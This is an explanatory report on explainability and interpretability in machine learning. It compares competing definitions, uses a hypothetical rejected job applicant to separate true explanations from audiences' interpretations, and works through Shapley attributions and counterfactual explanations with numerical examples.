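# Explanation and interpretation in machine learning: true statements about a system and how audiences read them

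## What do "explainable" and "interpretable" mean in machine learning?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to tell people why a computer system produced a particular output, such as why it turned down a loan application or ranked one job candidate below another. Much of the same work is called interpretable machine learning. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, traces the concern to the expert systems of more than three decades earlier, which reasoned from rules written by specialists, and describes the recent interest as a revival.

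The revival came about because engineers judge a trained model chiefly by how often its predictions are right on new cases, and that measure leaves out much of what people care about. A hiring system should pick productive staff, but it should also treat applicants lawfully and ethically, and nobody has a good way to write "ethically" as a quantity for a computer to maximise. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives this example and attributes the demand for interpretability to this mismatch between what is measured and what people want. The demand tends to go away when there is no mismatch. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, point out that no one needs an explanation from a machine that sorts mail by postal code, because people have studied the problem well enough to trust the result.

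### How a trained model reaches a decision

*Mathematical decisions and non-causal elements of explainable AI* (Kasirzadeh, 2019) describes a company that uses a program to screen job applications. The program rejects Nora, a competent candidate, and she wants to know why.

Such a program usually comes from supervised learning, which means that engineers fit it to past cases with known answers. They first have to turn "good employee" into something measurable. If staff turnover is expensive, the company may define a good employee as someone who stays a long time, and length of stay becomes the target to predict. People make that choice before any computing starts. The engineers then collect records of past employees. Each record pairs a list of features (measured inputs, such as years in the last job) with the answer, here how long the person stayed. The engineers assume that some unknown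 function *g* links features to answers, and they train the program by searching for a function *f* that comes close to *g*. A procedure adjusts the numbers inside *f*, called parameters, until the total error on the past records is as small as the procedure can make it. The company then feeds Nora's features into *f*.

A made-up example shows how simple the result can be. Suppose the company keeps three features and training yields this formula:

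score = 2 × (years in last job) − 1 × (employers in the past ten years) + 3 × (certificate: 1 for yes, 0 for no)

The company interviews everyone who scores 6 or more. Nora spent two years in her last job, has had four employers and holds a certificate. Her score is 4 − 4 + 3 = 3, so she doesn't get an interview. The calculation fits on one line, and anyone who sees it can redo it.

Lipton reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models by logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum like the one above into a probability, in this case that a borrower repays. The features include the average age of a person's accounts, the debt ratio and the number of late payments. FICO named interpretability as a reason for choosing the method.

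A deep neural network consists of many small units arranged in layers, which turn the features into a score. Each unit combines numbers from the layer before, applies a nonlinear function to the result and passes it on. The whole network is still a function *f* from features to a score, and anyone with access to it can read every parameter. But there may be millions of parameters, and they interact. An extra year in the last job might raise one applicant's score and lower another's, depending on everything else in their files, so no single weight records the effect of an extra year. Engineers specify how the network learns but not what it learns, and the numbers in the middle layers don't correspond neatly to concepts people already have. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) recounts how researchers have repeatedly found single units that respond to several unrelated concepts.

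Some formulas may be harder to understand than some neural networks. Under Lipton's strict test, a model is clear if a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every step in a reasonable time. A weighted sum with thousands of terms fails this test, as does a very deep decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions). A compact network might do better than either. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, counts a model as a "black box" if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if it is proprietary. By that definition, if the vendor keeps its formula secret, Nora faces a black box even if the formula has only three terms.

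### What people offer as explanations

Most methods for explaining a complicated model are applied after training, so the literature calls them post-hoc. Their outputs differ a good deal.

A feature attribution lists how far each feature moved the output from a reference point. A typical applicant with four years in the last job, three employers and a certificate would score 8. If this applicant is the reference point, Nora's score is five points lower, with −4 attributed to her years in the last job, −1 to her number of employers and 0 to the certificate.

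A surrogate is a simpler model that an analyst fits to the outputs of a more complicated one. The analyst can fit it across all cases or only to cases similar to a particular one. For example, a short weighted sum can copy a large network's scores for applicants who resemble Nora.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, Nora would have reached the threshold if she had spent three and a half years in her last job instead of two.

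An example-based explanation points to other cases, such as the three past employees whose records most resemble Nora's, all of whom left within a year. The categories overlap, and Kasirzadeh also classes counterfactuals as examples. Her illustration is Aron, who was hired with a CV very similar to Nora's except that he had stayed longer in his jobs.

The first two are the most widely used in practice. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people who work on explaining language software, ten in industry and five at universities. Eight had used SHAP, a family of feature-attribution methods, and seven had used LIME, which fits a local surrogate and takes the attributions from its weights. Eleven of the 15 found the methods they used insufficient for their purposes.

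### Attempts to define the two words

The literature uses "explainable" and "interpretable" in many different ways. "Explainable" can mean that a model comes with one of these products, and "interpretable" can mean the same thing or something else.

In 2016, Lipton examined how researchers used "interpretability" and concluded that the word had no agreed meaning, although papers continued to describe their models as interpretable. Researchers used the word for two different notions. One was transparency, which means that a person can understand how the model works, whether by following the entire calculation, understanding each part separately, or knowing how the training procedure behaves. The other was post-hoc explanation, which provides useful information about a model's outputs but may leave its mechanism obscure. Post-hoc explanation is possible without transparency. People, for example,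 are interpretable in the post-hoc sense because they give reasons for what they do, even though nobody can follow the workings of their brains.

The next year, Doshi-Velez and Kim defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present ...". This defines interpretability in terms of explanation, and they concede that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive. Their definition also makes interpretability depend on the person receiving the explanation, since what an engineer can understand may not be understandable to Nora.

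In 2018, Miller used "interpretability" and "explainability" to mean the same thing. Following an earlier definition by Biran and Cotton, he defined both as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. He used "explanation" for the answer to a why-question. An explanation is one way to understand a decision, but there are others, such as building the system so that its decisions are easier to understand. He also distinguished explanation from justification, which gives reasons to think a decision is good and need not describe how the system reached it.

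Rudin, writing in the same year, uses the two words as near opposites. An interpretable model is one whose form has been constrained so that it is useful to someone or respects known facts about its subject. A lender might require, for example, that the score never rises with the number of late payments. Rudin acknowledges that the details vary by field and that no single definition will cover them all. "Explainable" machine learning leaves the black box as it is and fits a second model afterwards to account for the first. In this usage, calling Nora's network explainable largely implies that it is not interpretable. Rudin prefers interpretable models, and gives the example of three if-then rules that use only a defendant's age and number of past crimes. They predicted re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts that needs more than 130 inputs.

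Some researchers adopted Rudin's distinction between the two terms. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), a survey of methods for models that work on networks of linked items, uses a close version of it, in which a decision tree is interpretable, whereas an explainable model is still a black box that post-hoc techniques might help people understand. But the distinction did not become standard. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that machine-learning researchers who rejected Rudin's case against explaining black boxes also stopped distinguishing between the terms. They say these researchers rejected it because models with constrained forms often perform worse and do not always give people the understanding they were meant to provide. Rudin disputes that such models perform worse on data with a few meaningful features, which is what a hiring or lending file usually contains.

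### Definitions that run in opposite directions

Some authors draw much the same distinction but swap the terms "explainable" and "interpretable." This is harder to deal with than disagreement over where the boundary lies.

Of the 15 people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed, ten tied interpretability to a model's inner workings, and ten tied explainability to its outputs, regardless of how it works inside. *Explain to Decide* (Rogha, 2023) reverses these meanings. It uses "interpretability" for why a model produced an output, based on the relation between inputs and outputs, and "explainability" for how the model produced it, based on its internal procedure. A reader who applied one source's definitions to the other would misread both terms.

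Sources also disagree about which property implies the other. *Teaching Responsible Data Science* (2019) cites the view of Gilpin and colleagues that explainable models are interpretable by default but that the reverse does not always hold. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds both this view and the opposite one in the literature, the opposite being that a model with transparent internals can explain its outputs by default. A third group makes no distinction. It seems to be large, since seven of the 15 people interviewed thought the words interchangeable. The interviews show that specialists within one part of a single field disagree, but the sample was too small, and too dependent on the researchers' own contacts, to establish how common each usage is.

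The confusion between the two terms has persisted despite complaints about it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a broad survey, objected to their "interchangeable misuse" and proposed that explainability concerns an accurate and comprehensible interface between people and a decision-maker. Two years later, Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, reviewed 58 papers, most of them surveys, and found no agreement. One of the definitions they quote as evidence comes from the 2019 survey, which had described interpretability as an ability to explain. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) distinguishes the terms but states that it will use them loosely and interchangeably. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that vague terms let some defenders of the field change their position when critics test their methods, but it offers only a glossary of provisional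 definitions for its own use. In October 2026, Zhong still saw no consensus.

### Interpretability as the study of a network's insides

Another use of "interpretability", further from Rudin's sense, has become prominent since 2020, when Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined "mechanistic interpretability". According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, he wanted to distinguish his work, which traced how units inside an image-recognition network combine, from the saliency maps that dominated the field at the time, which highlight the pixels to which an output is most sensitive. Elhage and colleagues gave the first explicit definition in 2021, comparing the work to that of a programmer trying to reverse engineer a compiled program into readable source code.

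A standard finding of this research is that language models continue the sequence "ABABA" with "B" partly because of induction heads, components that find an earlier "A" and pick up whatever came after it. This claim describes what happens inside the network between input and output, and researchers can test it by altering the components and checking whether the prediction changes.

The phrase "mechanistic interpretability" has since spread, and Saphra and Wiegreffe count four current meanings: research that establishes causal mechanisms inside a network, any research that looks at a network's internals, any work by one particular community of researchers, and the whole field of interpretability. The narrower meanings come very close to what other authors call explanation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines the discipline as the study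 of causal explanations of neural networks that evidence could refute. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe interpretability in general as the effort to understand what models learn "and why they behave as they do". Miller would call a question about why something happens a request for an explanation.

The word "interpretability" has also shifted from naming a property to naming an activity. Rudin uses it for a property of a model's form, and Doshi-Velez and Kim use it for an ability that depends on a human audience. Barez and colleagues use it for something researchers do, mostly to networks that Rudin would not call interpretable.

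The rest of this report uses "explanation" and "interpretation" as Kasirzadeh does, tying explanations to facts and interpretations to audiences. An explanation is a true statement that answers a why-question about a system's output. A statement offered as an answer but not yet known to be true is an offered explanation, and all the attributions, surrogates, counterfactuals and examples above start out that way. An interpretation is what a particular audience takes an explanation to mean, given what that audience knows, wants and regards as normal or right. In this vocabulary, a researcher who traces a prediction to induction heads is offering an explanation, even though the field is called interpretability.

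## What separates a true explanation from an audience's interpretation of it?

Nora, the candidate whom the hiring program turned down, could get an answer that satisfies her without being true. The company might tell her that her career shows a restless streak and that the job suits somebody settled. That answer is coherent whether or not anything like it affected her score. *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (Kasirzadeh, 2021) calls such an answer a "just-so story", which makes sense because it arranges events into an intelligible whole. Nora instead wants an answer with a factual foundation, one that is "empirically or mathematically true".

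Kasirzadeh's account, first published in 2019, rests on this requirement. Interpretation begins when somebody receives an explanation and judges it against beliefs, goals and norms they already hold. Nora and the company's lawyer may judge the same explanation very differently, but their judgements do not affect whether it is true. Kasirzadeh therefore treated explanation and interpretation as separate but closely related problems, whereas earlier definitions such as Miller's had combined them.

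Kasirzadeh includes mathematical truth because some explanations cite no cause. For example, a mother can't share 23 whole strawberries equally among three children because 23 is not divisible by 3. Kasirzadeh holds that part of the answer to Nora's question is also mathematical. Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, goes further and argues that machine-learning systems are best thought of as mathematical objects, which would make non-causal explanation the norm for them.

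### Five levels of explanation and what each takes for granted

The 2019 account arranges explanations in five levels, from facts about the whole set-up down to facts about one applicant. Each level comes with assumptions that a person must share to find the explanation acceptable.

A structural explanation starts with how the company represented Nora as numbers. The program needs a fixed list of measured features, such as her age, her education and the length of her previous jobs. Anything missing from the list can't affect her score, and a different list might have produced a different result. The true answer therefore includes the company's choice to represent her by these features, measured in this way. A person who finds that choice acceptable assumes that everything relevant to the job can be quantified and that the company measured the right quantities. *Beyond Model Interpretability*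 (Smart and Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a program that uses patients' past health-care costs to predict which of them will return to hospital. Cost is a poor measure here because a racial group that could not afford treatment has low costs and a lot of untreated illness, so the program underestimates its risk.

Statistical and optimality explanations concern how the program learned. Training keeps the total error on past cases small, but the engineers decide how to measure error. One common choice is the average of (*y* − *f*(*x*))², where *y* is how long a past employee stayed and *f*(*x*) is the prediction. This choice can affect whether an applicant gets an interview. Suppose five past employees had files identical to Nora's and stayed for 1, 1, 1, 2 and 10 years. The prediction with the smallest squared error is their mean, 3 years. If the engineers use the absolute difference instead,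 the best prediction is the median, 1 year. A company that interviews everyone with a predicted stay of at least two years would interview Nora under squared error but reject her under absolute error. A full explanation of her result would include the theorem that the mean minimises squared error.

To accept an explanation at this level, a person has to think that statistics about other people are a legitimate basis for deciding about Nora. Kasirzadeh draws a comparison with insurance, where averages over many independent cases settle near the expected value, so an insurer with more policyholders runs less risk that its pool will fail. But this fact about groups doesn't explain why a high probability, calculated from how others behaved, should justify a decision about one person. Most of science depends on statistical reasoning, and Kasirzadeh doesn't object to it in general, but asks for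 an argument that it suits a decision like this one.

People disagree about it. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, interviewed 19 people about invented cases where a computer refused someone a loan, a promotion or a cheap insurance rate. One participant objected that the computer was "simply reducing a human being to a percentage". Another accepted a young man's expensive car insurance because "young males are much more likely to have accidents".

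Kasirzadeh illustrates a decision made on grounds other than statistics with a case from a traffic court in Rhode Island. In April 2019 a 96-year-old man, Mr Coella, was charged with speeding in a school zone. He said he had been driving his 63-year-old son, who has cancer, to the doctor. The judge called him "a good man" and dismissed the case. Nobody asked how often drivers of his age reoffend. Whether a machine could learn to decide as the judge did is a question about technology, separate from whether a decision such as hiring calls for statistics. A person could believe that a machine could learn this and still think that hiring calls for statistics, or believe neither.

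The remaining levels draw on patterns in the data. Kasirzadeh based them on the ladder of causation, computer scientist Judea Pearl's ranking of kinds of causal knowledge. A correlational explanation gives associations, for instance between applicants' ethnicity and the program's rejections. The usual mistake is to read such an association as a cause. An association may be enough for someone who only wants to forecast the program's next output, but someone who wants to change the outputs needs to know what would happen if an input were different.

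A causal explanation would be that Nora's ethnicity lowered her score. Researchers who extract such claims from records of past cases need strong prior assumptions about how the variables relate, and an audience that doubts those assumptions will doubt the claim. There is also a dispute over whether anyone can intervene on ethnicity at all. It is easy to change an entry in Nora's file, but nobody knows how to describe an experiment that changes her ethnicity and everything in her life that has depended on it.

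Example-based explanations compare Nora with someone such as Aron, the successful candidate with the similar CV. She learns something from the comparison only if Aron is a suitable person to compare her with and the records include a fair range of people. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. Every person belongs to many groups, and the answer depends on which group is used. One proposed solution is to use the narrowest group for which there are adequate statistics, but someone still has to decide what counts as adequate.

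Kasirzadeh calls this conception of explanation maximalist. The levels complement one another, so there is no need to argue about which one gives the correct explanation. Nora may not understand all of them, but Kasirzadeh doesn't consider that a reason to leave any out. A company that offers only what laypeople can easily follow may be able to hide the main reason for its decision. A program that labels pictures of cats needs much less explanation.

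A drawback of this broad view is that the facts at the upper levels hold for Aron as much as for Nora, since the company measured both with the same features and scored both with the same function. These facts explain why the company decides as it does. Sometimes, as with the choice of error measure, they also explain why a particular applicant fell on the wrong side of the threshold, but often they don't. Nora probably wants to know why she failed when Aron succeeded, and many true statements about the program would not explain that.

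### Rejecting an explanation that is true

In the most important example in the 2019 account, the program finds correlations between five measured features of Nora and the decision, and these correlations explain her rejection. But an institution might have strong reasons to believe that Nora has dignity, that dignity matters for the job, and that no combination of measured features can stand in for it. Kasirzadeh writes that this institution disagrees with the explanation because it doesn't share the assumption built into the program that everything relevant is measurable.

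The institution seems to object to making decisions about people based on such correlations. It need not doubt that the program found them or that they led to the rejection. If it did, the example would be an ordinary dispute about facts. Similarly, in Kasirzadeh's other example, a person believes that some acts are wrong whatever their results. When this person hears that a system chose an act because it had the best total consequences, they may agree that the system chose this way and still resist the explanation.

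The 2021 version replaces dignity with a quality called "autonomy to overcome difficult circumstances". A society believes that Nora has this quality, that her background proves it and that it matters for hiring. The program's measured inputs, now four, don't capture it. The new example is easier to relate to a hiring decision, but it weakens the objection. If Nora's background can prove that she has the quality, the company might look for a way to record it and add it to the list, whereas adding a sixth feature in the earlier version wouldn't satisfy the institution that cares about dignity.

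### What the 2021 version changed

Kasirzadeh now distinguishes six kinds of explanation. Three concern design: how the designers represented applicants, what training data they used, and what mathematics and optimisation they relied on. The other three concern the features of a particular case: correlations, causes and counterfactuals, and examples. Kasirzadeh now groups counterfactuals with causes, whereas the 2019 account placed them among the examples.

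One argument for design explanations comes from aviation. Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8, crashed and killed all 189 people on board. The software that adjusted the plane's angle relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor malfunctioned, the software kept pushing the nose down. A list of the sensor's readings would explain each adjustment, but it would leave out the poor design that allowed one faulty sensor to have such an effect.

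In 2019, training data was mainly something to assume when judging an example-based explanation, but in 2021 it became a kind of explanation itself. If the company's records cover only applicants under 24, the program learns different patterns than it would from applicants of all ages, and this may be part of why it rejected Nora. The change shows that a single subject can fall on both sides of Kasirzadeh's line. It is a fact that the records left out older applicants, and this can explain a result, but saying it was acceptable to leave them out is a judgement.

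A framework called "reasons, values, stakeholders" has replaced the separate schema for interpretation. The reasons are the six kinds of explanation. The values are the ethical and social judgements behind the system, which the 2019 account had included among the background assumptions. For example, no prediction about applicants is certain, so a company has to decide whether it would rather turn away good candidates or hire bad ones, and it can't decide that on accuracy alone. The stakeholders come from an existing list of six groups: the people whom a decision concerns, the people whose data the system uses, and those who create, operate, examine or act on it. Kasirzadeh adds philosophers, ethicists, social scientists and other critics, because they too evaluate explanations.

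Kasirzadeh writes that "explanations are reasons", meaning reasons why something happened, in the sense that ice is the reason why a road is slippery. A person's reasons can also mean the considerations on which that person acted. Graff, in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, disputes the idea that the usual methods reveal a model's reasons in something like this second sense. Kasirzadeh's framework does not depend on that idea. Nora's short stay in her last job can be a reason why her score was low even if the program has no reasons for anything.

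Later work dropped the 2019 vocabulary. Smart and Kasirzadeh state in a footnote that they use "explainable" and "interpretable" interchangeably. They also add a kind of explanation that cites the social arrangements around a system, and illustrate it with an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher announces that a class of 50 will receive exactly one A, and Mary gets it after writing an original and thoughtful exam. Under that rule, such an exam wasn't enough to earn the A, so it is more accurate to say that she got it because her exam was the best in the class. Similarly, if the company Nora applied to interviews only its ten highest scorers, her rejection also depends on the other applicants, and analyzing her file alone would not reveal that.

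### When the true answer is that she is a woman

Suppose that gender is one of the program's features, that the true explanation of the rejection is that Nora is female, and that she fully understands this. Kasirzadeh (2021) writes that the explanation, even if true and understandable, is "not a good explanation". If Nora knows the relevant legal and ethical values, she will not accept it.

The case is plausible, although the bias often runs the other way. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reviews tests in which language models scored job applicants and finds a widespread preference for women. A rejected man could therefore receive an equally unwelcome answer. The direction of the bias may depend on how the employer words the job description.

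The fault may be, as Kasirzadeh says, an incorrect assumption about the relevance of gender to the prediction. But if women in the company's records really did leave sooner, perhaps because the company treated them badly, then gender would help to predict length of stay, and the program would have made no mistake about the data. Most people would still object to the rejection, which suggests that the fault is using gender at all, however well it predicts.

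"Good" has two meanings in the verdict. The explanation fails as a defence of the decision, but it answers Nora's question very well, because it tells her what happened and gives her grounds for a complaint. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, emphasise this second use. They call a decision contestable if the person concerned has information that can serve as a basis for demanding its revocation, and they count "If you were a man, you would have been offered an interview" as such information. The statement need not prove discrimination. It only has to show a serious possibility of error, so that someone has to review the case.

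Acceptability should therefore not decide which explanations people receive. A company has every motive to give the explanation people will accept most readily, and it can do so without lying, because several explanations are usually true at once and it can choose among them. Huang and Grote imagine an applicant, Kenji, whom the program would have hired if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. Smart and Kasirzadeh describe a rejected candidate in a similar position. One method identifies education as the main factor, another shows that changing the candidate's gender would reverse the outcome, and SHAP attributes the result to work experience, interview performance and age.

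Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this practice explanation hacking. In *Explanation Hacking* (2024), they argue that explanations should aim at understanding instead of only giving people feasible steps towards a better result. Huang and Grote reply that this may still be too little for someone who wants to contest a decision. Even if Kenji's race was not the main reason for his rejection, he would have succeeded as a white applicant with everything else the same, and that should be enough for a complaint. Their reply seems right, because an employer that gave Kenji only the most illuminating explanation might leave out the one he needs.

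### Understanding and accepting

Kasirzadeh uses "interpretation" to mean both what an audience takes an explanation to say and whether the audience finds it acceptable. The 2019 paper moves between these meanings. It requires explanations to produce understanding, but then describes interpretation as judging whether they are satisfactory or acceptable, and says that an explanation succeeds when the assumptions behind the decision match those of the person who receives it. Matching assumptions are neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. The institution that cares about dignity understands the program at least as well as the company does, while a manager who believes in statistical hiring may misread every number. The 2021 version comes closer to separating the two meanings, because it lists what each stakeholder needs to know separately from the values by which stakeholders judge.

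The judgement that an explanation is good enough, or that it justifies the decision, is better called acceptance and kept apart from interpretation.

The study by Binns and colleagues gives some evidence that ordinary people separate understanding a decision from thinking it fair. One participant called a decision "not fair at all really, but it's understandable" from the business's point of view. In an online experiment, 325 people read such cases and rated separately whether they understood the process, whether it used appropriate factors, whether it was fair and whether the person deserved the outcome. The researchers also asked whether people agreed with the decision, because early tests had shown that participants otherwise used the questions about justice to express agreement. Ratings of fairness and deservingness correlated fairly closely, at 0.69, where 1 is a perfect match. Understanding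 correlated less closely with the other judgements, at 0.40 for fairness, 0.40 for appropriate factors and 0.36 for deservingness.

These figures fit a distinction between understanding and acceptance, but the two are not independent. The researchers did not expect a strong link between understanding a process and finding its factors appropriate, since people may understand a process well and still find its factors inappropriate, but they found a positive correlation. Understanding may make people more favourable, or people who approve of a decision may feel that they understand it. The participants rated their own understanding, and nobody tested it. Unlike Nora, they were also judging invented decisions about strangers.

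Other authors draw similar distinctions. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* holds that the best explanation depends on the concepts a person starts with and what they want to do with it. An engineer who needs a guarantee about a model requires more detail than one who plans a crude adjustment. These claims concern which explanation serves a person best, not whether it is true. Zhong separates "sense-giving", in which someone constructs an account for others, from "sense-reading", in which a person makes sense of what they receive, and warns that success at giving doesn't guarantee success at reading. For Zhong, the reading starts before Nora hears anything, because an analyst must first make sense of the program. If the analyst misreads it, Nora may perfectly understand a false statement.

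Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, is concerned with acceptance. In one of his examples, a credit applicant learns that being 55 contributed 40% towards a rejection. The applicant now knows something about how the system reached its result, but not whether legal and social norms permit a lender to count age in this way, which Górski calls the question of justification. He proposes that a legal right to explanation should include an answer to that question. In Kasirzadeh's terms, this would put part of acceptance inside explanation, which could cause confusion. If nothing counts as an explanation until it justifies the decision, an applicant rejected for a bad reason has no explanation, even though she most needs to hear that reason. A law could avoid this by requiring the lender to state the facts and the justification separately.

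### Four combinations

An explanation can be true or false, and a reader can interpret it correctly or incorrectly. Interpreting it correctly means understanding what is being claimed, including any limits on the claim. In any of the four combinations, the reader may or may not accept the explanation.

If the company truthfully tells Nora that she would have had an interview if her file had said "male", and she interprets this correctly, she understands something about her rejection. She will probably not accept it as a justification, but that doesn't make her understanding any worse.

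A true statement can also mislead. Huang and Grote point out that a program may reject a woman who is not white when changing only her gender or only her race would not alter the result, but changing both would. If Nora were in this position, the company could truthfully tell her that she would also have been rejected as a man with an otherwise identical file. She would very likely conclude, wrongly, that her gender had nothing to do with the rejection. The company would not have to correct its statement, but it would also have to tell her about the combined change.

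Suppose instead that Nora was rejected because of her gender, but the company tells her the reason was her short stays with past employers. She understands this perfectly. She turns down a better offer to stay longer in her next job, then applies again and is rejected again. Clearer wording would only have made her more confident in the false reason. On Kasirzadeh's account, she never received an explanation, even though she understood what the company told her.

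Finally, Nora may misread a false statement. She hears the same story about short stays and takes it as a polite way of saying that the company prefers men. The company didn't mean that, but the program did mark her down for being a woman, so her belief is correct by luck. Another applicant, equally suspicious of the same sentence, might be wrong, and neither could tell whether they were right without a way to examine the program.

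## What makes an explanation of a model's decision true?

Nora couldn't examine the program, so she couldn't check what the company told her about her short stays. But even someone with the whole formula may be unable to judge the claim that her short stays lowered her score by 20 points, because it doesn't say what the score is being compared with. It could mean 20 points fewer than a typical applicant, or 20 fewer than she would have had with longer stays. Many explanations are incomplete in this way, and they are neither true nor false until somebody specifies the comparison.

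### Two true lists

Suppose another company scores applicants with this formula:

score = 10 × (average years per job) + 5 × (degree level, 0 to 3) + 2 × (test mark, 0 to 10)

The company interviews everyone who scores at least 50. One applicant has averaged one year per job, has a degree at the top level and got 8 in the test. She scores 10 + 15 + 16 = 41, so she doesn't get an interview.

The average applicant has three years per job, degree level 2 and a test mark of 6, and scores 52. This applicant has two years less per job than the average, which lowers her score by 20 points, at 10 points a year. Her degree adds 5 points and her test mark adds 4. The three contributions sum to −11, the difference between her score of 41 and the average applicant's 52.

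The company could also compare her with applicants who have worked on short contracts. They average one year per job, a degree level of 2 and a test mark of 9. They score 38.

| | Years per job | Degree level | Test mark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her points | 10 | 15 | 16 | 41 |
| Contributions against the average applicant | −20 | +5 | +4 | −11 |
| Contributions against short-contract applicants | 0 | +5 | −2 | +3 |

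Both lists of contributions are true, but they seem to contradict each other when their reference points are left out. Job length seems either to have lowered her score by 20 points or to have made no difference, and the test mark seems either to have helped or to have hurt. The lists are consistent because they compare her with different groups. She did better in the test than the average applicant but worse than people from short contracts.

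The second list is true but doesn't explain why she was turned down. People on short contracts are typically turned down too, so comparing her with them only explains why she scored three points higher.

### The Shapley formula

Because the features in a neural network interact, an analyst needs a rule for dividing the difference in scores among those features. The usual rule is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and divides a payoff among players who earned it together. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) examines several methods that treat the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff.

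The analyst starts with the reference case and replaces its values with the applicant's, one feature at a time, noting how far the output moves at each step. The order of replacement can matter, so the analyst averages over every possible order. For feature *i*, the average is

φᵢ = (1/*M*) × Σ [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)] / C(*M* − 1, |*S*|)

Here *M* is the number of features. The sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*, including the empty set. C(*M* − 1, |*S*|) is the number of such sets the same size as *S*. To find *v*(*S*), the analyst gives the features in *S* the applicant's values, gives the others the reference values, runs the model and subtracts its output for the reference case.

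The formula is simpler for a weighted sum. Changing feature *i* from its reference value *b*ᵢ to the applicant's value *x*ᵢ moves the output by *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ), where *w*ᵢ is the feature's weight, regardless of which features the analyst changed earlier. Every square bracket therefore contains the same number. The sets of each size have a combined weight of 1/*M*, and there are *M* possible sizes, from 0 to *M* − 1, so the weights of all the sets add up to 1. The contribution is then φᵢ = *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ). For job length against the average applicant, this is 10 × (1 − 3) = −20.

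Merrick and Taly illustrate interaction between features with a toy model for a removal company that recommends an applicant only if he is a man and a good lifter. When a recommended man is compared with a woman who lifts poorly, each feature gets half the credit, because changing only her sex or only her lifting ability would not have been enough to get her recommended. When he is compared with a man who lifts poorly, lifting ability gets all the credit.

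An analyst can also use a whole group as the reference. Merrick and Taly prove that, for most of the methods they examine, the result is the average of the attributions computed against each member. In their invented pool of applicants, 10% are women who lift poorly, 40% are men who lift poorly and 50% are men who lift well. Gender gets 0.05 and lifting gets 0.45. These numbers are facts about the model and the pool together, since the model treats the two requirements alike and lifting gets nine times the credit because the pool contains few women.

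An average can also hide large contributions. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in a certain hour. The hour of day was the largest factor in over 60% of the individual comparisons, but its average contribution was only 3 rentals because positive and negative contributions cancelled out. They also tested a method that draws reference values evenly from the whole possible range, using a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. Nearly all the credit went to capital gains, because almost every imaginary reference person had some. Over 90% of the real people in the data had none, including the person whose prediction they were explaining.

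In these cases the attributions are correct for the chosen comparison. The original formulation of SHAP has a different problem, which Merrick and Taly show with a second toy model that recommends every man and ignores lifting. When features are missing, this formulation averages the output over people who share the known features, instead of filling in values from a reference case. Every good lifter in the pool is a man, so learning that someone lifts well raises the expected output from 0.9 to 1, as does learning that the person is male. The two features therefore get equal credit, although lifting never affects the output. This result is true as a statement about what one can infer from each feature but false as a statement about what the model used, and it could help an employer who hires only men to deny doing so.

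Merrick and Taly conclude that the person who wants the explanation should choose the reference deliberately. In one of their examples, a lending model rejected a high-income borrower whose predicted risk of default was 0.28. When they compared this borrower with all applicants, the credit score, income and debt ratio each contributed 0.00. When they compared the borrower only with accepted applicants, the contributions were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts mattered most in both comparisons. A rejected applicant who asks "why me?" is probably comparing themselves with accepted applicants, so the first comparison would wrongly suggest that income and credit score were unimportant.

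### Changes that would reverse the decision

A counterfactual explanation is true if changing the input as stated, and in no other way, makes the program give the other result. If the applicant in the example had averaged 1.9 years per job, she would have scored 19 + 15 + 16 = 50 and got an interview. A perfect test mark would have given her only 45, so it would be false to say that a better test would have been enough. Her degree is already at the top level, so job length is the only feature that could have changed the decision by itself.

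But job length contributed 0 in the comparison with short-contract applicants, because she and they have the same job length. Again, this doesn't contradict the counterfactual, which compares her with a version of herself who stayed longer. True explanations can look contradictory because they make different comparisons, so it helps to find out what each one compares before asking which is right.

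*Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization* (Fleisher, 2023) describes disagreement between explanation methods as one of the biggest problems they face. Some of this disagreement is probably harmless, but some is not, because the methods usually estimate their numbers from samples. With 100 reference cases, Merrick and Taly's 95% confidence interval for the contribution of the hour of day to bicycle rentals ran from −36 to 15. Two analysts could easily have reported opposite signs for the same comparison, and at least one would have been wrong. With all the test data, the interval shrank to between 0.0 and 5.1.

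According to Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, supporters of counterfactual explanations say that these cannot be false, because they come from the black box itself. This is right as long as someone ran the program and reported the result correctly. But a true counterfactual is rarely the only one. The applicant would also have reached 50 with 1.5 years per job and a perfect test mark. If the company tells her that she "needed" 1.9 years, that is false, because the change was sufficient but not necessary.

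### Surrogates, examples and design choices

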